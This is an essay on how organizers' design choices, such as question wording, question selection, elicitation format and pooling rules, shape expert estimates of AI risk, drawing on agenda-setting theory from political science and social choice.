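# How facilitators' choices shape expert judgment on AI risk

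## How expert judgment on AI risk is collected

Most published estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence come from asking experts. A researcher or institute asks a panel of experts questions such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction or when machines will outperform people at every task, then combines the replies into a few numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Some exercises are plain questionnaires, while others use structured expert judgment, a fixed, documented procedure for drawing out and combining estimates.

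The organizer of an expert-judgment exercise is the person or body that designs its questions, answer formats, panel and analysis. An organizer who also moderates discussion, summarizes answers and feeds them back to the panel acts as its facilitator. Any use of expert judgment raises the question of how much these people's choices shape the result. The question is especially pressing for AI risk, because there is seldom an outcome to check the answer against.

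### Why the numbers come from opinion

An analyst of a familiar risk starts from a base rate, meaning how often the harm has occurred in comparable cases. Insurers, for example, count house fires. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can compare an aircraft's record with that limit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the aviation rule to illustrate that a regulator can enforce a threshold only if someone has quantified the risk.

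Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organization SaferAI, note that there is little data on harms directly traceable to AI systems. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline risk could be. For human extinction, there are necessarily no past cases to draw on.

Katja Grace, who leads a series of large surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that policy already depends on guesses. An official who chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it has guessed at the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone wrote the guess down. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever happens to decide. Murray and colleagues add that errors are easier to see in numerical predictions.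 If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and no rise appears, its makers know they must review it, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong.

This is a good reason to ask experts but a weaker reason to believe any particular figure they give, and Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) set a stricter condition in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, where they say that experts should stand in for data only when the data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of collecting more.

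### What an expert's probability means

A probability can describe a relative frequency, as when 2% of a certain kind of pump fails each year, or a degree of belief. Extinction caused by AI will happen once or not at all, so an expert who puts it at 5% can only be reporting a belief. One way to give the belief content is to think of a bet: the expert regards $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. (Nobody could collect on this particular ticket, which is one reason why questions about extinction are awkward to elicit honestly.)

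Organizers often want to know whether such beliefs deserve trust, and the usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen, and likewise for her 50% and 90% forecasts. Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts, so it doesn't apply to a single estimate of extinction risk. Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the same average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

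Hanea and colleagues advise organizers to ask experts for a lower and an upper bound as well as a best estimate. If the quantity is a frequency, the bounds can be read as percentiles of the expert's uncertainty about it. For a unique event, the bounds have no clear meaning in ordinary probability theory, and Hanea and colleagues would then use only the best estimate in later calculations. They would still ask for the bounds, because imagining how one might be wrong should improve the best estimate. They call this a sensible intuition that researchers have not tested enough.

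### The one-off survey

In a one-off survey, the organizer defines a population, writes to its members, and collects one set of answers from each person who replies. Respondents work alone and do not see each other's answers.

The largest AI example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents and the October 2023 edition had 2,778. For the 2023 edition, the team gathered contact details for everyone it could find who had published in six leading venues in 2022, and wrote to about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team offered payment, generally $50, and sent repeated reminders. Of those contacted, 15% took part. The team had refined the questions beforehand by having trial respondents explain aloud how they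 understood each one.

Software randomly assigned each respondent only some of the questions, so most questions reached between 5% and 50% of the sample. For several topics, random groups received different versions of the same question. This is called a split-sample test, and it lets an organizer measure how wording affects answers.

In October 2025, AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared since, so the 2023 edition is the latest with published findings.

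According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the strength of surveys is that they reach people with direct knowledge of technical progress. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### The Delphi panel

A Delphi panel questions experts in repeated rounds. The experts answer anonymously and give reasons. The facilitator compiles the answers and reasons and sends them to the panel, whose members may then revise their answers. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

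Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for using the Delphi procedure. Anonymous exchange lets experts learn from one another's reasoning with less pressure to conform or defer to status. Repeated rounds also remove merely apparent disagreement, such as when two people rate a risk differently because they read its definition differently. Their study is the main Delphi exercise on AI risk so far. A core team of five ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, and published the results in June 2026.

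### Structured elicitation: the IDEA protocol

Risk analysts in engineering, food safety and ecology often use smaller groups and tighter procedures, such as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Its developers had modest budgets in mind. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) points out that conservation projects can rarely afford face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator.

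Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a sequence that begins with recruiting a diverse group of experts. Each expert first investigates the problem independently and submits a private, anonymous estimate. The facilitator combines these estimates and shows the experts how their own compare. The group then discusses the differences, and the facilitator steers members towards evidence and towards reasons an estimate might be wrong. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst aggregates the second set with a formula.

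IDEA sits between two older protocols. In the Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts do not discuss their estimates. The analyst weights each expert's estimates by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, the group talks until it can settle on one distribution. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the three. Current advice for all three is to use roughly four to ten experts, far fewer than in a survey of thousands, and guidance for IDEA suggests about 20 questions in a day.

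Murray and colleagues apply IDEA to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break the total risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each uncertain quantity, but are not asked for the total. A computer then draws random values from the resulting distributions many thousands of times and multiplies each set together to get a distribution for annual damage. The final figure in such an exercise depends on how the analyst divided the problem as well as on the experts' answers.

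### The forecasting tournament

In a forecasting tournament participants give probabilities for many events, update them as they learn more, and receive scores once the outcomes are known. A common score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* expects a score of

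*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on her answer, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But she has little incentive to be careful when estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. If she believes it is 1% and reports 0.1%, her expected score rises by only 0.00008.

Nobody can score forecasts for the year 2100 in time to pay a prize. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a research nonprofit, therefore also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions). They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning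 and tried to persuade one another.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a cross between a survey and a tournament. In each wave, it asks a standing panel new questions and collects reasons along with numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) draws on 1.7 million words of these reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, ran in April and May 2026.

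Readers can easily mistake what kind of number an exercise has produced. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. An answer of 23% is a predicted share of votes, not the probability the panelist assigns to the scenario. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected, and the institute corrected the wording.

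### Median, mean and the pooled curve

Whatever the format, the organizer usually wants to combine the experts' answers into one. The formula for doing this is called the pooling rule. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 15.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 60% to 99%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 23.4%.

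Real answers about extinction have this lopsided shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the 1,321 researchers who answered one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean is the probability an outsider would hold after deciding to trust one respondent picked at random. AI Impacts leads with the median. Saeri and colleagues report means for the likelihood of catastrophe and medians for their ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

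Forecasts of dates need more processing. In the AI Impacts survey each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve from the gamma family through each person's three points, which yields that person's probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that the milestone will have arrived by year *t*. They then average the heights of all *n* curves at every year:

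*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The "50% by" date that newspapers quote is the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%. It may differ from both the median and the mean of the dates that individuals would have named. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that the analyst must use judgment both in fitting the curves and in combining them.

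### The organizer's decisions, in order

An organizer makes many choices before pooling the experts' judgments. Hanea and colleagues review the main steps of an elicitation and find that advice on them is far from unanimous. Experiments support some of the advice, some is a matter of practicality, and some has no support. An organizer has to make roughly the following choices, including those before and after the elicitation itself.

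1. What decision or debate the numbers should inform, who pays, and who sits on the design team.
2. Which format to use, and so whether the experts will ever learn what the others think.
3. Which questions to ask and which to leave out.
4. How to word them: the definition of the harm, the time horizon, and what respondents should assume about the rest of the world, such as whether governments act.
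5. What form an answer takes. A respondent might write in any number, tick a point on a five-point scale, or give the year by which an event becomes 50% likely.
6. Where the answer is a choice among categories or ranges, which outcome options to offer and where to draw the lines between them.
7. Who counts as an expert, how many to invite, what the invitation reveals and what it pays.
8. What respondents read or practise beforehand, which of them see which questions, and in what order.
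9. What the facilitator feeds back between rounds, how discussion runs, and when it stops.
10. Which answers to exclude, how to weight the rest, and which pooling rule to apply.
11. Which result becomes the headline figure, the one number or sentence that the summary and the press will repeat.
12. What to publish alongside it, including the full questionnaire, the spread of answers and the raw data, and how to word the press release.

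## What agenda-setting power is, and the argument that facilitators have it

Organizers often have two or more reasonable options for each of the choices listed above. Agenda-setting power is how much a conclusion would have changed if the organizer had made a different defensible design choice. Suppose an organizer asks a panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and the median answer is 4%. With a slightly different but equally reasonable definition of catastrophe, the same panel's median would have been 9%. The organizer's power over this figure is then at least five percentage points.

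For a numerical conclusion we can write this down. Let *D* be the set of defensible designs, *d* the design the organizer used, and *C*(*d*) the figure it produced. The organizer's power over the figure is

max |*C*(*d*′) − *C*(*d*)|, taken over every other design *d*′ in *D*.

Nobody can run every design in *D*, so comparing two or three of them gives a lower bound.

The organizer of an exercise may have a lot of power over one of its conclusions and little over another. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions on their severity scale could move individual risks across it. The count of 18 could therefore change even if the underlying probabilities hardly did.

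A design is defensible if a competent organizer could justify it beforehand, without knowing what answer it would give. This criterion is the weak point of the definition, because organizers can understate their power by dismissing every rival design, and critics can overstate it by counting sloppy ones as defensible. A partial check is to look at the designs other competent teams have used for the same question.

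Agenda-setting power is easy to confuse with manipulation, which means choosing a design to get a certain answer. Manipulation requires agenda-setting power, but an organizer can have that power and never think of using it that way.

Experts' own biases are errors they would make under any defensible design. If AI researchers underrate a risk however the question is worded, changing the wording won't reveal the error. But these biases can't be cleanly separated from the effects of design, because the organizer decides whose biases enter the panel, and a design often affects answers through respondents' habits, such as spreading probability over whatever options they see.

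Sampling error is how much a result would vary if the organizer repeated the same design with a new sample of experts. It shrinks as the panel grows, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about six points with 272 respondents and about two with 2,778. A larger panel does not reduce the effect of a question's wording. Published intervals normally cover only sampling error. Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects variation among the experts' answers but excludes any effect a different severity scale would have had on them.

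Finally, some choices that change the results are ordinary skill in design. An organizer who replaces an ambiguous question with a clear one is being competent, even if the median answer falls by half, because the ambiguous version was never defensible.

### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists became interested in agendas because some issues never come up for decision. Researchers had studied who held power in a town by looking at who won open disputes. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), which developed an argument from their earlier "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this approach missed "nondecision-making", in which people confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating the community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Similarly, if an expert survey leaves out a harm, the panel's answers can't show how worried its members are about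 it.

Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more strictly. For them, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict, B complies, and B does so for fear of a sanction. A sentry who shouts "halt" at a trained soldier has no power over him if the soldier would have stopped anyway out of respect for orders. They class manipulation as a kind of force, since a manipulated person has no choice about complying. An organizer has no sanctions to threaten and usually no conflict with the panel, so by this standard organizers have influence at most. The counterfactual definition drops all three conditions, because someone relying on the 4% figure needs to know whether it could as easily have been 9%, whether or not anyone threatened the experts.

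*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias built into institutions. The counterfactual definition also covers both, so telling them apart requires further evidence about what the organizer intended.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, gives a more exact account. Its basic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Condorcet, needs only three voters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide which AI risk their institute will study first.

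- Ana prefers cyberattacks to bioweapons to unemployment.
- Ben prefers bioweapons to unemployment to cyberattacks.
- Chloe prefers unemployment to cyberattacks to bioweapons.

Cyberattacks beat bioweapons by two votes to one, bioweapons beat unemployment, and unemployment beats cyberattacks, so the majority preference is circular. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the order the chair chooses determines the outcome.

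| First vote | Option held back | Choice if members vote sincerely | Choice if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks or bioweapons | Unemployment | Unemployment | Bioweapons |
| Bioweapons or unemployment | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Unemployment |
| Unemployment or cyberattacks | Bioweapons | Bioweapons | Cyberattacks |

With sincere voting, the option held back always wins. Members who plan ahead can prevent that. In the first row, Ana sees that cyberattacks would later lose to unemployment, her last choice, so she votes for bioweapons in the first vote, and bioweapons win. But the order still decides the result, and a chair who expects such foresight picks a different order.

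Cycles like this may be uncommon. According to Gerry Mackie, even William Riker, a political scientist who distrusted majority voting, granted that cycles that nobody has contrived are "quite rare". But order can matter without a cycle. Some parliaments take proposals one at a time and stop as soon as a majority accepts one. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) points out that, if members vote sincerely, an option that would beat each of the others head to head is sure to win only if it comes up last or second to last.

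McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, modeled policies as points in a space, such as a map with spending along one axis and strictness of regulation along the other. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers points closer to it. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a point that no other can beat in a majority vote. McKelvey proved that when there is no such point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A chair who knows everyone's preferences could therefore lead the group, through a series of majority votes, to a point that every member likes less than the starting point. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the proof to much more general preferences.

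*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows how much the chair's power depends on the assumptions. The chair must know all the voters' preferences, the voters must vote sincerely even when they are nearly indifferent, and the number of proposals must be unlimited. The paper measures the chair's practical freedom by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. If the voters nearly share a common center, the yolk is small, and leading them away from that center takes a long agenda that jumps between distant positions. Plausible agendas therefore tend to end near the center.

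Voters who plan ahead restrain a chair who must announce the whole agenda before voting begins. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) find in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that this restraint largely disappears when the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With enough rounds, she gets her favorite policy even when voters plan ahead, provided that for every other policy, she and a majority both prefer some alternative. That condition almost always holds in the standard map model with three or more dimensions. A Delphi facilitator who rewrites questions between rounds has the same kind of flexibility, although the panel isn't choosing a policy by majority vote.

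In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) began with a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on which aircraft to own. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, over which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose a fleet they favored. One meeting can't show what the club would have done under another agenda, so they also ran committees in the laboratory, where members eliminated options vote by vote. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

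Members of the laboratory committees had little chance to talk, and several theories predicted that discussion would weaken the agenda's effect. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) describes a new experiment designed to make discussion easy. The agenda was still a predominant factor in the groups' choices.

### From votes to judgments

All these voters are saying what they want, but experts are supposed to say what they believe. The closest theory for experts is judgment aggregation, which studies how a group can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree, so he takes inflation off the agenda and asks the board about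 two other propositions.

| Proposition | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The economy will grow | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| If it grows, prices will rise | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The board accepts both new propositions, and together they imply that prices will rise. No member has changed any belief.

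Dietrich defines three ways a voting system can be protected against changes to its agenda. A system has basic agenda-insensitivity if changing the agenda never reverses the group's judgment on a proposition that stays on it. Full agenda-insensitivity extends this protection to implicit judgments, which follow logically from those the group has voted on. Focal agenda-insensitivity protects both explicit and implicit judgments, but only those on which every member agrees.

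He then proves that these protections are very hard to get. For any agenda with more than one issue, the only fully insensitive systems either copy a single member's judgments or return the same answer whatever the members think. If a system has basic insensitivity and meets the modest requirement of following its members when they agree on everything, it must be a dictatorship on agendas with dense logical connections, such as a ranking of three or more options. Adding focal insensitivity extends that result to nearly every agenda.

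One of the exceptions, the nested agenda, is very important for expert surveys. An agenda is nested if its propositions can be ordered so that each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on. Judgments about the size of a risk have this form, since anyone who thinks a risk is at most 1% must also think it is at most 5%. A majority vote on each proposition always agrees with the median member. If the experts' beliefs are fixed, the choice of thresholds cannot change the median.

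An organizer can change the group's estimate by splitting the question into parts. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that a dangerous AI system will exist and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Another puts these chances at 10% and 90%, so both believe the overall risk is 9%. An organizer who asks for the two parts separately, averages each and multiplies the averages gets 50% × 50% = 25%, a figure neither expert accepts. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first and then averaging the results would give 9%.

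The analogy between votes and probability estimates also fails because McKelvey's theorem requires at least two dimensions, and a single probability has one. Majority votes between numbers on a line cannot form a cycle, so an organizer can't use a series of them to lead a panel from 1% to 90%.

Unlike preferences, estimates can also be factually wrong. If the order of votes decides which aircraft a club buys, there may be no correct purchase to compare with the result. But when two wordings of a question produce estimates of 4% and 9%, one estimate is probably closer to the truth, and an organizer may have good grounds for preferring the wording that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that majority rule is itself good at "tracking the truth" under certain conditions. A dependence on design is therefore both a sign of power and a problem to solve, perhaps by testing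 the designs on questions with known answers.

The difference that most increases an organizer's power is that experts may form their opinions only when asked. Voting theory takes preferences as given, and Dietrich likewise assumes that each person's judgments stay the same whatever is on the agenda. He says that if they changed with the agenda, there would be further sources of manipulation, which he does not model. But an expert who has never thought about the chance of human extinction by 2100 has no number in mind, so she makes one up when asked, using whatever the question supplies. An organizer can then change the answers themselves, in addition to any effect of the rule used to pool them.

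### Three hard cases

An organizer can have agenda-setting power without any stake in the answer. If she tosses a coin to choose between two equally good wordings, she may publish 4% where the other wording would have given 9%. This counts as power under the definition even though she had no idea which way she was pushing the result. I think that is right, because the figure depends on the wording just as much as it would if she had cared about the answer. A statement of competing interests covers only motive. Saeri and colleagues' core team declare no competing interests, and report that their funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the data collection or analysis. These facts are reassuring about manipulation, but they don't show how much the results depend on the design that the bank reviewed.

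Suppose an organizer copies an earlier survey word for word so that the results will be comparable. Someone else made the original choices, but she could have changed them, so she has power over the level of the new figure. She may have very little power over the trend, because if the wording adds three points in both years, the effect cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. It won't cancel if experts now understand the wording differently, or if a different sort of expert replies. If journal reviewers would have rejected any other questionnaire, much of the power lies with them and with whoever wrote the first version.

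An organizer who lets the panel write its own questions gives up some power, but someone still has to choose the panel, set the deadline for suggestions, merge those that look alike and decide how many to keep. With a hundred suggestions and room for twenty questions, the rule for cutting the list may matter as much as the suggestions. Some of the power also passes to the most active panelists, as it did to Plott and Levine, who were ordinary members of the flying club.

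### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that facilitators, and organizers in general, have substantial agenda-setting power is as follows.

1. For most expert exercises, several designs are defensible.
2. Those designs lead to materially different conclusions.
3. Experts do not undo the difference when they answer.
4. Readers see the result of one design and do not see what the others would have produced.

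If the first three premises are true, the organizer has power over the exercise's conclusions. If the fourth is also true, that power extends to the people who use those conclusions.

Several designs are defensible. Twelve decisions with only two reasonable options each would allow 4,096 designs. Professional standards narrow the choice. An organizer who follows the IDEA protocol, for example, doesn't have to decide whether experts give private estimates before they talk. But the established protocols contradict one another on whether experts should discuss their estimates at all, and Hanea and colleagues found that no well-powered experiment has compared them. Protocols also deal mainly with procedure, so they can't settle whether a million deaths is the right threshold for a catastrophe.

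Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, that the designs give materially different conclusions. The evidence on this comes mainly from experiments that vary the wording of a question or the outcome options. The premise also needs a standard for "materially." A move from 4% to 9% would change the decision of a regulator who acts at 5%, but not of one who acts at 1%. Some results are surely stable. Feld and colleagues' finding about voting suggests that these are likely to be found where a group is close to a common center, because such a group is harder to lead elsewhere. If nearly every expert thinks a risk is above 1%, no fair question will produce a median of 0.01%. The premise is therefore true of some conclusions and false of others, so a critic has to show that it holds for the one in dispute.

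The objection to the third premise is that experts can complain about a question, explain their answer in a comment, or refuse to take part, and this sometimes works. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale whose ten areas of harm did not include harm to AI systems. The team told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. Experts found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. The team left the item out of its main severity chart.

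In that case the defect was visible in the wording. An expert who reads one clear wording cannot know that another clear wording would have led her to give a different number, so she has no reason to complain. If experts do complain, the organizer decides what to do about it. If an expert refuses to answer, the published figure reflects only the answers of those who didn't refuse. The third premise is therefore strongest for well-made questions, which are the ones that matter here, and weakest for clumsy ones.

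Organizers often publish their questionnaires, and some publish their data, as Saeri and colleagues have done in full. Readers can therefore check the wording and recalculate the results with a median in place of a mean. This is a serious answer to the fourth premise for choices made after the experts replied. It is a much weaker answer for earlier choices, because the data contain no answers to questions the organizer didn't ask. Riker thought the same difficulty ruined majority voting. Mackie quotes him as saying that unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

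Riker's conclusion is too strong for surveys, because a split-sample test can compare two designs. Grace and colleagues ran such tests on some topics, so readers can see how much the design changed the answers. Running a second version of the panel, the invitation or the discussion is much harder, so readers usually have only one result for those choices.

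## Which questions are asked

The organizer chooses the list of questions, and that choice can determine the conclusion even if every answer is honest and correct. For example, a panel might rate disinformation, job losses and extinction, and put disinformation first. A newspaper might then report that experts consider disinformation the greatest risk from AI, even though most of the panel would have ranked concentration of power higher if it had been on the list.

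### Omission and emphasis

Omissions are hard to spot because results cover only the questions that were asked. Comparing a closed list with what similar people write when they can name anything can reveal them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 of their respondents eleven future scenarios, from deepfakes to a loss of meaning in a world without work, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. None of the scenarios was about privacy, hype, or the public's misunderstanding of AI. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a similar population an open question for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Each of those three worries came up more often than existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival).

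Grace and colleagues let respondents add a scenario of their own. Only 115 did, about 9%, and three quarters of them said their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. Adding an item takes more effort than rating one already on the list, so an "other" box is weak protection against omission, although respondents who added nothing may have been content with the list.

How much a survey emphasizes each topic also shapes its results, though more gradually. Almost everyone in the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, while only about half rated the eleven scenarios. The team had a good reason, since it wanted to learn how much the wording of an extinction question matters. As a result, though, the survey documents researchers' views on extinction much more thoroughly than their views on, say, inequality.

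### Scoreable questions and built-in assumptions

Organizers who want to know whether their experts forecast well need questions whose answers will soon be known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Models released soon after the survey closed showed that these forecasts were much too low.

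A list of questions chosen because they can be answered quickly fills up with test scores, release dates and investment totals. These are easy to score but only distantly related to harm. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of political accountability, may never have a measure that everyone accepts, so an organizer who insists on scoreable questions will leave them out.

Questions can also presuppose something that an expert would dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a report on a survey of national security practitioners, acknowledges that all its findings assume AI has great potential. A practitioner who thinks the technology is oversold can still answer questions about adopting it, but her answers won't show her doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", presupposes that the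 respondent is worried. In 1.4% of the answers, respondents said that nothing worried them. Another 542 of the 4,260 people in the sample left the question blank, for unknown reasons.

A survey question can include an assumption without misleading readers, as long as they know about it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, conditional on such machines existing. A researcher who gives an 80% chance that they will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the risk from these machines at 4%.

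Readers tend to overlook the assumption behind a conditional estimate. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Omitting the assumption probably did little harm here, because a separate question without it also had a median of 5%. If the assumption were less certain, the conditional and unconditional estimates could differ widely.

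### Two surveys, two pictures of the same profession

Of the available evidence, the surveys by Grace and colleagues and by O'Donovan and colleagues best show how much the choice of questions matters. Both teams wrote to tens of thousands of people who had recently published AI research, and the surveys took place less than a year apart.

Grace and colleagues wanted forecasts, so besides the questions about bad outcomes, they asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, when machines would outperform people at everything, and how likely an explosive acceleration of technology would then be. They concluded that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community" rather than confined to a few experts.

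O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) set out to test whether public debate and technology companies' priorities reflect what AI researchers think. They object to treating researchers as having "privileged access" to the future, and say that asking for probabilities, as the 2023 survey did, reveals little about diversity or uncertainty among researchers. In their own questionnaire, respondents chose harms and benefits from lists taken from a survey of the British public, and agreed or disagreed with statements. It also included the open question about the respondent's greatest worry, which 3,718 people answered.

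The most common worries were malicious use of AI (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

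These findings are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood elections with misinformation. If she is asked for the probability of extinction, her answer adds to the evidence that the profession takes that danger seriously. But she may well name misinformation if asked for her greatest worry, which adds to the evidence that the profession is worried about something else. If everyone in the field answered as she did, the median in the first survey would be 5% and nobody in the second would name extinction.

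The 2023 survey contains evidence that real researchers somewhat fit the picture O'Donovan and colleagues drew. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, rather than how probable it was, misinformation came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. These answers came from the same group of people who gave the much-quoted 5%.

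An organizer can also make concern look nearly universal by choosing a statement that is easy to agree with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed with a series of statements, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A respondent can agree with this without ranking catastrophe above any other worry or saying how likely it is.

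| What the organizer asked | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extremely bad outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| How much concern a catastrophe from wrongly set goals deserves | Grace and colleagues | Seventh of eleven scenarios |
| The one thing that worries you most | O'Donovan and colleagues | 3.4% named existential risk |
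| Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 77% agreed |

Other differences between the two large surveys may explain some of the contrast in their results. The UCL team recruited from a preprint server instead of leading conferences and journals, offered no payment, and ran its survey several months later. But these differences can't explain why Grace and colleagues got two such different results from one sample.

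Organizers have less control over what people say in response to an open question, but they still have to sort the answers. At UCL, one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and coded the rest by hand, allowing up to three categories per answer. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

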